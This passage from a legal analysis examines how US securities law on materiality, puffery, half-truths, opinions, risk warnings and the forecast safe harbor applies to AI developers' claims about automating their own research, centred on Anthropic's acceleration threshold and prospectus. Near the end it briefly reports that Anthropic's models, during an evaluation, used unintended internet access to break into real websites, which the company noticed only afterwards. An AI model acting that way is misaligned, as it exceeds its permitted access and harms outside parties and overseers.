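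Under the bulletin, more deviation is tolerable where less precision is attainable, so a 10 percent error in employees' estimate of uplift is less serious than a 10 percent error in a count of merged lines. The staff also thought investors would care if managers habitually adjusted earnings by amounts "just short of a percentage threshold". A similar concern applies to Anthropic's public statement that acceleration had not reached a factor of two, when one of its indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's threshold, however, triggers safety measures rather than accounting corrections.

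### A small chance of a very large change

Suppose that investors value a company's existing business at $100 billion and see a 10 percent chance that research automation will double that value. Weighted by probability, that chance adds $10 billion to the company's value. The company also has a coding tool that is 99 percent certain to produce savings worth $100 million. Those expected savings are worth $99 million, about a hundredth as much.

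Now suppose that the company exaggerated both claims. If the true chance of doubling was 5 percent, the company was worth $105 billion, and people who bought at a $110 billion valuation overpaid by about 4.8 percent. If the coding tool saves nothing at all, they overpaid by less than a tenth of a percent. The claim about doubling is therefore far more likely to be material, even though it was off by only five percentage points and the claim about the coding tool was completely false.

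A statement about a trivial gain can still matter as evidence about a large one. Investors don't care much how many hours engineers spend typing, but if they read that AI writes 80 percent of the code and raise their estimate of the chance of doubling from 10 to 12 percent, they will pay $112 billion instead of $110 billion. If the 80 percent figure was false, they have overpaid by about 1.8 percent. The company would say that the figure is no evidence of how fast its research moves, and the hypothetical engineers in the previous section show that it would have a point. The plaintiffs would reply that the company published the figure so that investors would draw a conclusion from it.

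By this arithmetic, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousandfold rise would be worth about as much as the whole existing business, so any remark about research becomes material if the possible gain is large enough. That would bring back the avalanche of trivial information that Marshall wanted to avoid. In *Basic*, however, the Supreme Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude, not multiplying them, and it wanted concrete signs that the event was a real possibility. It suggested looking for these signs at the highest levels of the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations.

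For research automation, comparable signs might include a formal decision that the company has met its automation threshold, or a large order of computing power that makes sense only if agents will run the experiments. A court can find out whether management was acting on a 10 percent chance, even though an outsider can't observe the chance itself. Without any such sign, a remark about machines designing their successors is speculation, however large the imagined payoff.

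### When a judge calls a statement puffery

Materiality is in principle a question for a jury. The Supreme Court wrote in *TSC* that judging what a reasonable shareholder would infer requires "delicate assessments", which are "peculiarly ones for the trier of fact." But judges end many cases much earlier by ruling that no reasonable investor could have relied on the words. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't demand a company's internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Shareholders who doubt a claim about AI research automation would therefore have to show that it is definite enough to be false before they see any logs or survey responses.

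A leading example is *Singh v. Cigna Corporation*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided in March 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a Medicare business for $3.8 billion and told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules. It also published a code of ethics in which executives praised integrity. Between April 2014 and December 2015 it received more than 75 notices of compliance failures, and in January 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare members. The court called the code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and also rejected the claims based on the company's annual reports, because the statements in them were "tentative and generic".

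The judges compared Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker whose investors had won an earlier appeal. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution equipment and clean record, and said its environmental teams were "on duty 24 hours." Investors could picture what the company was doing and rely on it. By that standard, a developer probably can't be sued for telling investors it "takes oversight of its AI seriously." A claim that it logs all critical AI development activity and searches the logs for suspicious behavior is much more like JinkoSolar's statements.

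Judges look first at how vague a statement is and whether anything could prove it false. "Significant resources" has no agreed meaning, but a court can compare a stated percentage with company records. The records don't have to be public, because plaintiffs who get past the motion to dismiss can demand them. A claim about the share of code written by AI can therefore be definite enough for a lawsuit even if the company has never explained how it measured that share and readers can't check it.

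Whether a general statement is actionable depends partly on its context. Cigna had surrounded its assurances with warnings about complicated and changing regulations, which the Second Circuit read as a sign of caution. But general language can become actionable when a company repeats it to calm investors about a particular worry. In 2015 a federal judge in New York let claims proceed over Petrobras's statements about its own integrity, because the Brazilian oil company had made them repeatedly to reassure investors during a corruption scandal.

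*Singh* did not rule out such claims. *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, by Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, cites a later ruling against Signet Jewelers over its codes of conduct and ethics. Judge Colleen McMahon let the case continue and held that *Singh* "did not purport to change the well-established law regarding materiality." An executive who boasts in a launch video that AI is transforming research is probably safe from liability, but the same words are riskier on an earnings call, in answer to an analyst who asks whether spending on AI is speeding up research.

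A statement's vagueness also affects whether investors can sue as a group. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court held that courts may presume investors in a well-developed market relied on a public misstatement, because the share price would reflect it. A company can rebut this presumption by proving that its statement did not affect the price. Goldman Sachs tried to do so when shareholders accused it of concealing conflicts of interest with assurances such as "Our clients' interests always come first."

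Mann's *Justices curb securities-fraud class actions, albeit gently* describes a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. The justices agreed unanimously that courts must consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it affected a company's stock price. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of a company that says "we have faith in our business model" and later announces that its quarterly earnings missed expectations. The announcement may not correct the earlier statement, so a fall in the stock price afterward is weak evidence that the statement had kept the price high. But six justices also held that the company must prove its statement had no effect on the price.

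Mann thought the decision might have "little bite". Paul, Weiss, which represented Goldman, said in *Supreme Court Holds That Courts Must Consider All Evidence Relevant to Price* that it gave defendants a meaningful opportunity to defeat class actions. Later events favored the firm's reading. The Second Circuit vacated the class certification in August 2021 in *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc.* (2021). The trial judge certified the class again, but in August 2023 the Second Circuit ordered it decertified because the generic statements did not match the specific bad news closely enough.

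A developer that says "AI is transforming our research", and later reports that its models are improving only 1.2 times as fast as before, would benefit from the same mismatch between a general statement and a specific correction. If it had said "our models are improving twice as fast", the later figure would correct that statement directly. Investors in an unlisted developer can't use the presumption of reliance, because no public market sets the price they pay. They have to prove that they relied on the statement, although large investors in a private company can usually ask questions that the public cannot.

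Legal scholars have long objected that the puffery doctrine rests on a guess about how investors behave. Jennifer O'Hare argued in *The Resurrection of the Dodo* (1998) that judges had revived an old defense from sales law and were using it to dismiss securities cases too early. Stefan Padfield, in *Is Puffery Material to Investors? Maybe We Should Ask Them* (2008), surveyed investors about statements that judges had found immaterial, and many considered them important. But survey answers don't show how people would trade, and people tend to say yes when asked whether a statement matters. Executives would also say much less if every optimistic remark could lead to a trial.

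The objection is stronger for AI research than for most subjects. An investor who hears a retailer boast about its stores can visit one, look up the company's sales and compare them with those of its rivals, but outsiders know little about what happens inside an AI developer except what the developer tells them. When the total mix of information contains so little else, even a vague phrase from a chief executive may change what a reasonable investor believes.

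### Rulings on claims about AI

The closest rulings concern what a company's AI products can do, not whether AI is building AI. The clearest is about Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to assess borrowers. Its executives had called the AI "magical" and predicted that it would "shine" in risky periods. Mealey's (2023), a litigation news service, reports that a federal judge in Ohio held these words to be puffery. The judge held that another of Upstart's claims, that its model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems, was verifiable and actionable. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, the ruling, issued on September 29, 2023, dismissed only part of the case. The judge allowed shareholders to try to prove that Upstart had lied about its loans, but did not find that it had.

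The difference was that a court can count loans and compare interest rates. A newer complaint against Upstart is more technical. *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an investor sued in April 2026 over statements promoting the company's Model 22. He alleges that the model was calibrated too conservatively and overreacted to bad economic signals, which reduced approvals and revenue. To win, he will need to show that Upstart told investors something untrue about the model, since poor performance alone doesn't make the company's description false.

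A similar gap led a federal judge in California to dismiss *Dolly v. GitLab Inc.* in August 2025. Shareholders had alleged that GitLab, whose platform helps teams develop software, and three of its executives knowingly misled them about its AI features. Law360's *Dolly v. GitLab Inc. et al* notes that the judge gave the shareholders another chance to show how the technology had fallen short. Law360's review of the year's cases, *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), discusses the ruling in connection with the phrase "we believe", which presents a claim as an opinion. Opinions are subject to separate rules, set out in the Supreme Court case *Omnicare*. The review also describes a case in which claims based on technical descriptions of AI survived a motion to dismiss, while those based on plain-English versions did not. That makes sense if the technical terms committed the company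 to particular facts about how its system worked.

Shareholders have sued Tesla and Apple over statements about products that had not yet arrived. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit over Tesla's statements about its self-driving technology, in part because some of them concerned future plans, but allowed the shareholders to amend their complaint. Apple's shareholders sued in June 2025 over new AI features for Siri, its voice assistant, which the company had announced a year earlier and then delayed. They alleged that Apple had no working prototype at the time of the announcement. A company that describes a feature as though it exists is making a claim about the present, which could be checked against engineering records, while a prediction of when the feature will ship gets more legal protection.

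Courts do not seem to give AI claims special treatment. Law360 (2025) counted 34 securities class actions related to AI from 2023 to mid-2025, 12 of them in the first half of 2025. Judges had ruled on motions to dismiss in nine of the cases, which were no more likely to survive than the average securities suit. Nine rulings are weak evidence about the odds, but they suggest that judges are applying existing doctrines, under which mentioning AI does not make a statement more important or more excusable.

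### Which claims about research automation could be actionable

Statements about threshold status and acceleration have the strongest case for materiality. A company either has or hasn't determined that it met its threshold, and its leaders make that decision, as with the board resolutions the Supreme Court mentioned in *Basic*. The determination also commits Anthropic to costly security work and further reporting. The difference between "may imminently meet" on November 2 and "have met" on November 10 could easily matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. Anthropic could answer that its test is voluntary and rests on judgment, since it only has to expect a doubling, which would make the conclusion hard to prove false. But whether and when the company made the determination are ordinary facts.

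A statement that models are improving twice as fast as in a named period is also specific enough to be false, and it could affect a developer's value considerably. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it automates its own AI research, so it would struggle to argue that they don't care how fast that automation is progressing. SEC staff made a similar point about small business segments that management describes as crucial to future profits.

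The share of code written by AI is easy to check against records, but its importance depends on the company. Sundar Pichai told investors on the October 2024 earnings call that the share at Google was more than a quarter. If the true figure had been 15 percent, his statement would have been definite and false. But Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising, and Pichai did not say how much faster the engineers had become. *Basic* requires courts to weigh an event against the totality of a company's activity, so a ten-point error would probably matter more at a developer that plans to automate research than at a company with a large existing business.

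The multiples for output per engineer look more precise than they are. A plaintiff who challenged the eightfold figure would first have to establish which of its two baselines Anthropic meant, and the company could defend whichever one made the figure true. The later multiple of more than 45 reportedly appeared in the amended prospectus. It is riskier for the company because Section 11, which is stricter, applies if the figure was still there when the registration statement took effect.

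The claim that the median employee in Anthropic's poll reported around four times as much output is separate from the claim that this estimate is right. A company that invented such a poll, or left out the low answers, would have misstated a fact. A company that accurately reported what its staff believed, and warned that they might be wrong, would be hard to sue even if the true uplift turned out to be far smaller.

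OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is a forecast, and forecasts have separate protection. Its declaration in September 2026 that it had achieved an AI research intern is a claim about the present, but without a stated test for what counts as one, a plaintiff would struggle to prove the claim false. The supporting details would be easier to check. For example, a court could compare OpenAI's statement about how often people had to intervene in successful tasks with its logs.

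The claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" is more definite than Upstart's "magical" but less definite than its claim about loans. No record could show whether a tool was instrumental. The plainer statement that the team used early versions to debug training could be proven false, but it describes a modest contribution that would matter to few investors. OpenAI's statement about "early signs" of recursive self-improvement is the most likely of these to count as puffery because it names no system or metric, even though it refers to the most valuable event. Under *Basic*, an event of that size can be material even at a low probability, but a plaintiff still has to identify a definite statement that was untrue.

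This gives companies an incentive to be vague. Anthropic defines its threshold, explains its code share in a footnote and names some of its errors, and a plaintiff can test each of those details. A company that posts about "early signs" gives a plaintiff almost nothing to test. Companies still have some reasons to be specific, because published caveats become part of the "total mix" of information available to investors, and investors may learn to discount vague claims. But a lawyer who wants to reduce the risk of a lawsuit will often advise removing the number. A narrower definition of puffery would let courts act on some boasts, but courts mostly judge what companies have chosen to say and can't make a company state a baseline.

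### Investors in other companies

People who lose money on a claim about AI may not own shares in the company that made it. In early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information, fell by more than 10 percent in a day after Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its Claude Cowork product. On February 23, IBM's shares fell by about 13 percent after Anthropic published a post about using its coding agent to modernize COBOL, a programming language still common on IBM's mainframes. Anthropic was not publicly traded at the time, so investors who wanted to act on its announcements had to trade shares in other companies.

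Both announcements were about products, not about AI building AI, and a fall on the same day doesn't prove that the announcement caused all of it. But they do show how one developer's statement can change what investors think another company is worth. A claim that research is moving twice as fast could do the same to many software companies at once, if investors conclude that their products will be easier to replace.

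If such a claim were false, most people who sold in response could not sue the developer. In *Menora Mivtachim v. Frutarom* (2022), shareholders of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) sued over statements by Frutarom, an Israeli company that IFF had bought. They alleged that Frutarom had lied about its own business before the merger by concealing bribes, and that IFF's shares fell when the truth came out. The Second Circuit held that they had no standing under Rule 10b-5 because investors can sue only over statements about the company whose securities they bought or sold, and the alleged lies were about Frutarom, not IFF.

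IFF's shareholders could not sue over lies told by a company IFF was about to own, so IBM's shareholders would have even less chance against Anthropic, which has no such tie to IBM. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the same result in a case about the electric car maker Lucid. Shareholders in a company that owns a stake in an AI developer have the same problem if the developer makes a false statement about itself. They could, however, sue their own company if it repeated the statement to them and the other requirements for fraud are met.

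The courts had a practical reason for the restriction. A claim about AI can move the price of hundreds of stocks, and if everyone who traded any of them could sue, a single careless sentence might create more liability than the speaker could pay. As a result, an unlisted developer can disturb public markets, but only the relatively few people who trade its own securities can bring a private suit against it under Rule 10b-5. The SEC is not bound by this standing rule, so it could act where IBM's shareholders could not. But it would still have to prove that the statement was materially false and that the developer made it in connection with trading in securities, which is harder when the statement is a blog post about programming.

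## Half-truths, opinions and risk warnings

A true, definite and important statement can still mislead investors because of what the company left out. American courts apply separate rules to omitted facts, opinions and warnings about risk. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic made two statements about its own acceleration that raise questions under these rules. If either was misleading, it was probably because it understated how fast Anthropic was moving or how easily the company could miss a change of pace. No court has found either statement misleading.

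### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquid products in large tanks, the largest being No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy, high-sulfur fuel. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41 percent. Moab Partners, an investment fund, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the antifraud rule that covers false and misleading statements. It argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results, and that its silence about the sulfur limit was itself fraud.

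In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. As Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* explains, Rule 10b-5(b) forbids omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so investors must identify a statement that the omission distorted. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the Court's definition of a pure omission, in which a speaker "says nothing" in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, describe a half-truth as a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out "critical qualifying information." Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

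An AI developer whose research has doubled in speed can therefore stay silent about it without violating Rule 10b-5(b). But suppose a developer tells investors that its staff produce four times as much with AI, while knowing that its models are improving no faster than before. Investors would naturally take the figure as a sign of faster progress. Even if the figure is accurate, the company could be liable for letting them draw that conclusion.

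Silence is riskier in a prospectus. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11, which also makes a company liable for leaving out of its registration statement a material fact that SEC rules required it to include. Item 303 applies to a prospectus, so a company that knew its research was accelerating, and expected this to have a material effect on its revenue or costs, might have to disclose the trend even if it had never mentioned the subject. The Court also noted that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

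The justices did not decide how to tell a half-truth from a statement that is merely incomplete. The Ninth Circuit had addressed that question in *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), where a hospital company announced a share buyback without mentioning that other companies were interested in acquiring it. Shareholders who sold too early sued. The court ruled against them because the announcement created no false impression about a takeover, but said the result might have been different if the company had suggested that no merger was imminent. Under that test, a developer that publishes the share of its code written by AI doesn't also have to publish its rate of acceleration, but a developer that says it is still below a threshold could create a false impression by omitting how close it is.

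### Opinions and their basis

Statements about acceleration are usually estimates, and the law treats many estimates as opinions. The leading case concerns Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. When Omnicare sold shares in 2005, it wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers complied with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11.

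In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if the opinion includes a false fact. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of an executive who believes the company's televisions have the best picture because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. Even if the belief is sincere, the executive has misstated a fact if competitors have the technology too.

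Investors can also sue if the company left out facts about the basis for its opinion. They expect a company that offers a legal opinion to have made some inquiry first and to give an opinion that fits with what it knows. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer, or knows that the government disagrees, the opinion can mislead even if it is sincere. But Kagan did not require companies to report every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, the company may keep the objection to itself, because investors know that opinions often come from weighing conflicting evidence. Courts must also consider any hedges and disclaimers that accompany the opinion. To win, investors have to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which Kagan called "no small task."

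The Second and Ninth Circuits have since applied this reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug maker had expressed optimism about winning approval for a multiple sclerosis treatment without revealing that regulators had repeatedly questioned the design of its trials. The Second Circuit rejected the claims because the company's optimism did not conflict with the regulators' concerns, and because experienced investors knew that regulators and drug makers discuss such problems throughout a trial.

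Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what counts as the basis of an opinion. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It objected to the staff survey and thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Publishing the survey's size and wording alongside such a conclusion lets readers judge how much to trust it. If a company publishes only the conclusion, readers will probably assume it did more work than it did, which makes *Omnicare* relevant.

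### Warning about something that has already happened

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the main risks of investing in them. They usually write these warnings as things that could happen, such as "a data breach could damage our reputation." Such a warning can mislead if the event has already happened.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earlier warned investors that privacy and security problems could harm its business, and its next two quarterly reports said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held in June 2021 that shareholders could sue over those reports,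 because describing a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead investors if the harm has already begun. Google had fixed the flaw by the time of the reports, but the court thought investors might still care that it had existed. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

The same court went further in a case about Facebook, which had warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to user data could harm its business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained user data. It argued that the warning was accurate because nobody yet knew of any harm to its business. In 2023 a divided Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument. It held that Facebook had presented improper access as hypothetical when it had already occurred, and that shareholders did not have to show that the business harm had also begun.

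Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on November 6, 2024, and dismissed it on November 22 as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided they should not have taken it. They did not rule on the legal question. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stood, and its rule continued to bind federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

Other appeals courts had been more lenient. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a medical device company had warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales when it had already dropped one. The Third Circuit rejected the shareholders' claims because the company had warned about lower sales, not about losing a distributor, and the shareholders had not shown that sales were already falling when it issued the warning. In an unpublished 2015 decision about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth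 Circuit reasoned that risk warnings are by nature about the future and that investors should not expect them to reveal a company's current problems.

The Ninth Circuit's rule gives investors more information, but it can make risk sections longer and less useful. A large company has small data breaches constantly, and if it has to mention each one whenever it warns about breaches, investors may overlook the serious ones. The Third Circuit's approach avoids some of this but lets a company protect itself by wording its warnings carefully. A company that warns about "harm to our business from improper access" could stay silent about improper access that has already happened until it harms the business.

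### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on August 14, runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized the report as saying that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covered events only up to July 15. Anthropic's assessment was therefore a month old when it was published, which Mowshowitz says "seems like quite a while" at the current pace.

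METR had access to a private version of the report. Brinsa recounts that METR examined internal data and interviewed Anthropic's researchers from August 12 to October 29. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but the company considered a higher factor plausible. METR derived its figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, measures meant to detect faster research before it shows up in finished models, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

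The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In the scaling policy's example, a year at double the baseline rate brings an 81-fold gain, and a year at 1.97 times the rate would bring a gain of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish those two outcomes reliably. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the true factor was above two would then be about 44 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would have put the chance lower, but evidently not low enough to dismiss.

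METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and it did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a dangerous model. It thought the models might have crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, which supports Anthropic's public conclusion. METR's main criticism was that readers could not tell from the public report how close the judgment was.

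*Macquarie* would not protect Anthropic, because the company did not stay silent about how fast its research was moving. An investor would argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a half-truth. The number matters because Anthropic's own policy calls for expensive security work at that point, and readers told that the company is below it would probably assume that Anthropic was fairly sure of this. Anthropic would answer that the statement reflected its central estimate, and that readers told the speedup was significant but less than twofold should have considered 1.9 a possibility. Both readings are reasonable. It would also matter whether readers could see that Anthropic had removed a qualification from that passage, because they would then know that the sentence may be incomplete.

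*Omnicare* fits the episode better, since Anthropic was giving its judgment about something hard to measure. The judgment appears sincere, so the investor's case would have to rest on what Anthropic omitted about the basis for it. METR's criticism would not help much, because METR published it in November and Anthropic could not have disclosed it in August. But the figures that imply 1.97, and the acknowledgment that the factor might exceed two, were in Anthropic's own private report. Omitting them is more serious than leaving out one junior lawyer's objection, because the doubt was the company's own. It is less serious than leaving out a known contrary government ruling, because on balance the company and most of the researchers involved still favored the published conclusion.

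An investor might also cite the Alphabet decision and argue that "not yet" presented something that may already have happened as a future event. But Google knew that its software had exposed private data, while Anthropic only thought that its acceleration might have passed a factor of two. A court would have to extend the rule to cover a company that was unsure whether the event had happened.

Even with a persuasive argument about the wording, a plaintiff would still lack much of what a fraud case requires. Anthropic's shares did not trade on a public market in August, so the plaintiff would need to have bought or sold them privately, relying on the risk report. The most plausible plaintiff is a seller. If faster research makes Anthropic more valuable, an employee who sold shares in September after reading that the factor was below two might have accepted too low a price, like the shareholders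 in *Basic* who sold before the merger. A buyer would have to argue that faster research made the shares worth less, because it made the company more dangerous or more likely to face regulation. Some investors may believe this, but the loss would be hard to prove in dollars.

The plaintiff would also need evidence of scienter. Anthropic had a possible motive for understatement, since crossing the threshold would have brought burdensome duties. But it gave METR the private version and let METR tell the public how the two versions differed. The plaintiff would have to explain why a company committing fraud would help expose it within three months.

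Readers also learned more before Anthropic went public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions two later safety documents for Anthropic's models. One estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times and the other about 1.7 times. These figures may not measure exactly what the August report measured, and a reader could have taken them as further evidence that a twofold speedup was some way off. On November 5, though, METR published its review of the August report and its own estimate that the October pace on well-specified tasks was about double the earlier pace. Anyone who bought shares in the later public offering could have read both. Section 11 would not help those buyers either, unless Anthropic had repeated the August statement in its registration statement.

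Shareholders who suspect a half-truth normally know only what the company published. In this case, METR's review made part of the private version public. Without the review, an investor could not have known that the private version was worded differently, or quoted it in a complaint.

The rules are also harder on Anthropic than on a competitor that publishes no risk report. Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot of new information "that it did not have to disclose," but Anthropic exposed itself to the charge that it had left something out by putting its acceleration in writing.

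### A warning reworded within a week

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Zinner compares three versions of one of the warnings. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after it had occurred. In the November 2 amendment, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterward. Anthropic kept this acknowledgment in the next amendment, on November 10, in which it also announced that it had met its threshold.

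The October wording looks a lot like the warnings in the Alphabet and Facebook cases. Anthropic said it might fail to detect an acceleration, and a week later it disclosed that it had already missed one. The Third Circuit's distinction between an event and the harm it causes might not help the company, because the warning was about the event itself. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the October wording would probably be acceptable, since a reader would not expect a risk factor to include past failures.

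A court would still have to decide whether the missing history was material. Facebook's users had lost control of their data, but Anthropic's investors may have lost nothing, and might even have gained, when the company was slow to notice that its research had sped up. The history matters more for what it implies about the company's controls. Anthropic's safety policy depends on recognizing when progress has doubled, and the company wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". An investor who knows that the company has already missed one acceleration has reason to doubt that it will catch the next in time, which could affect how likely they think an accident or a government intervention is.

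The older wording probably misled few people who could sue. Only the final registration statement counts under Section 11, and Anthropic was still delaying the statement's effective date in the third amendment, on November 17, so nobody could have bought shares in the offering relying on the October version alone. Someone who traded Anthropic's shares privately between October 26 and November 2 could try a claim under Rule 10b-5, but would have to show reliance on that one sentence, an intent to deceive or recklessness, and a loss that the sentence caused. The company's quick correction would make intent harder to prove. But if Anthropic knew about the missed acceleration before October 26, the plaintiff could ask why the company had left it out.

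SEC staff may have asked for the change. They read the prospectuses of companies that are going public and often ask them to replace a hypothetical warning with a specific one. The agency publishes this correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so outsiders usually learn only later whether a change was the company's idea. If the staff did ask for this one, their review got the warning changed in a week, before the sale, when a lawsuit would have taken years.

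As Zinner quotes them, the added words still leave out when Anthropic missed the acceleration, how large it was and how long the company took to notice. An investor could argue that a company that admits a failure should describe it well enough for readers to judge whether it matters. Under *Brody*, that argument would succeed only if the added words created a false impression, for example by suggesting a brief lapse years ago when the company had missed most of a year's acceleration. Nothing public indicates that they created one.

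*Omnicare* is less relevant to this episode, because a company that admits it missed something is stating a fact, not an opinion. The case would apply if Anthropic had written that it believed its monitoring would detect any acceleration in time. That statement would be hard to defend if it didn't mention the earlier miss.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic described past events alongside future risks. Nolan quotes its statement that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI. Other warnings were conditional. Anthropic wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, and that misaligned behavior inside the company could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls." Writing about the August report, Mowshowitz had pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and broke into real websites,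 and that the company noticed only in a later review. A court reads a prospectus as a whole, so whether the conditional warning was misleading would depend on whether Anthropic had disclosed those incidents elsewhere in the filing.

The hardest sentence to judge may be one that Anthropic removed from the prospectus on November 10: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." That was a statement of fact, and nothing public suggests it was false. But a company decides when to make such a designation, so it can keep the sentence literally true by postponing the decision. If Anthropic's leaders had already concluded that a model exceeded the threshold and were only waiting to record it, the sentence would have been a half-truth. On November 2 Anthropic added a warning that it might imminently meet the threshold, so that charge is much harder to sustain for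 the next eight days. For the week before the warning, an investor would need evidence beyond the prospectus of what the leaders believed at the time.

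## Predictions and the safe harbor

In the same November 10 amendment that removed that sentence, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The statement describes the present but is based partly on a forecast. American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. This protection depends on who makes the forecast, where they make it, and how much of the statement is about the future.

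### How the 1995 statute works

Congress created the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Many members thought investors were filing too many frivolous suits, and many companies had been avoiding forecasts altogether, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress (Securities Litigation Reform)* (1996). The safe harbor appears in two nearly identical sections of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Section 77z-2, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers suits under the Securities Act of 1933, such as Section 11 claims. Section 78u-5 covers suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including Rule 10b-5 claims.

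To use the safe harbor, a company must first show that its statement was forward-looking. The definition includes financial projections, "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. A target date for an automated researcher is an objective for future operations. A prediction that AI models in general will improve twice as fast next year fits the definition less well, because it is neither a plan nor a financial projection. The company would probably have to argue that the prediction was an assumption behind one of its own plans.

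The company must also have been subject to SEC reporting requirements when it made the statement. Its officers, directors and employees are also protected when they speak on its behalf. A private developer that files no reports has no statutory safe harbor, even if many investors read its blog.

Some statements fall outside the safe harbor even when a reporting company makes them. Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO) or a tender offer, and those in financial statements that follow standard accounting rules. A company also loses protection for forecasts about its own business for three years after an order in a government case finds that it violated the antifraud rules or forbids it to violate them. The SEC can grant exceptions. If a listed developer settled an SEC case about exaggerated AI claims, its later forecasts could be easier to challenge.

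If no exclusion applies, the company can win in any of three ways. It can show that the forecast was immaterial. It can show that it identified the forecast as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. It also wins if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. In a suit against the company, the plaintiff must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with that knowledge. Recklessness is not enough, though it is for an ordinary Rule 10b-5 claim.

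Because any one of the three is sufficient, adequate warnings can protect a forecast even if it is dishonest. In a 2010 case about the laser manufacturer Cutera, the Ninth Circuit held that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant if the warnings are adequate. Executives in California could in principle publish a target date they did not believe, with adequate warnings, and still defeat a private suit.

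When a forecast is spoken, the speaker must say that it is a forecast and that results could differ, and must refer listeners to a readily available document with the detailed warnings. The statute creates no duty to update a forecast, so it doesn't require a company that later loses confidence in a predicted date to withdraw it.

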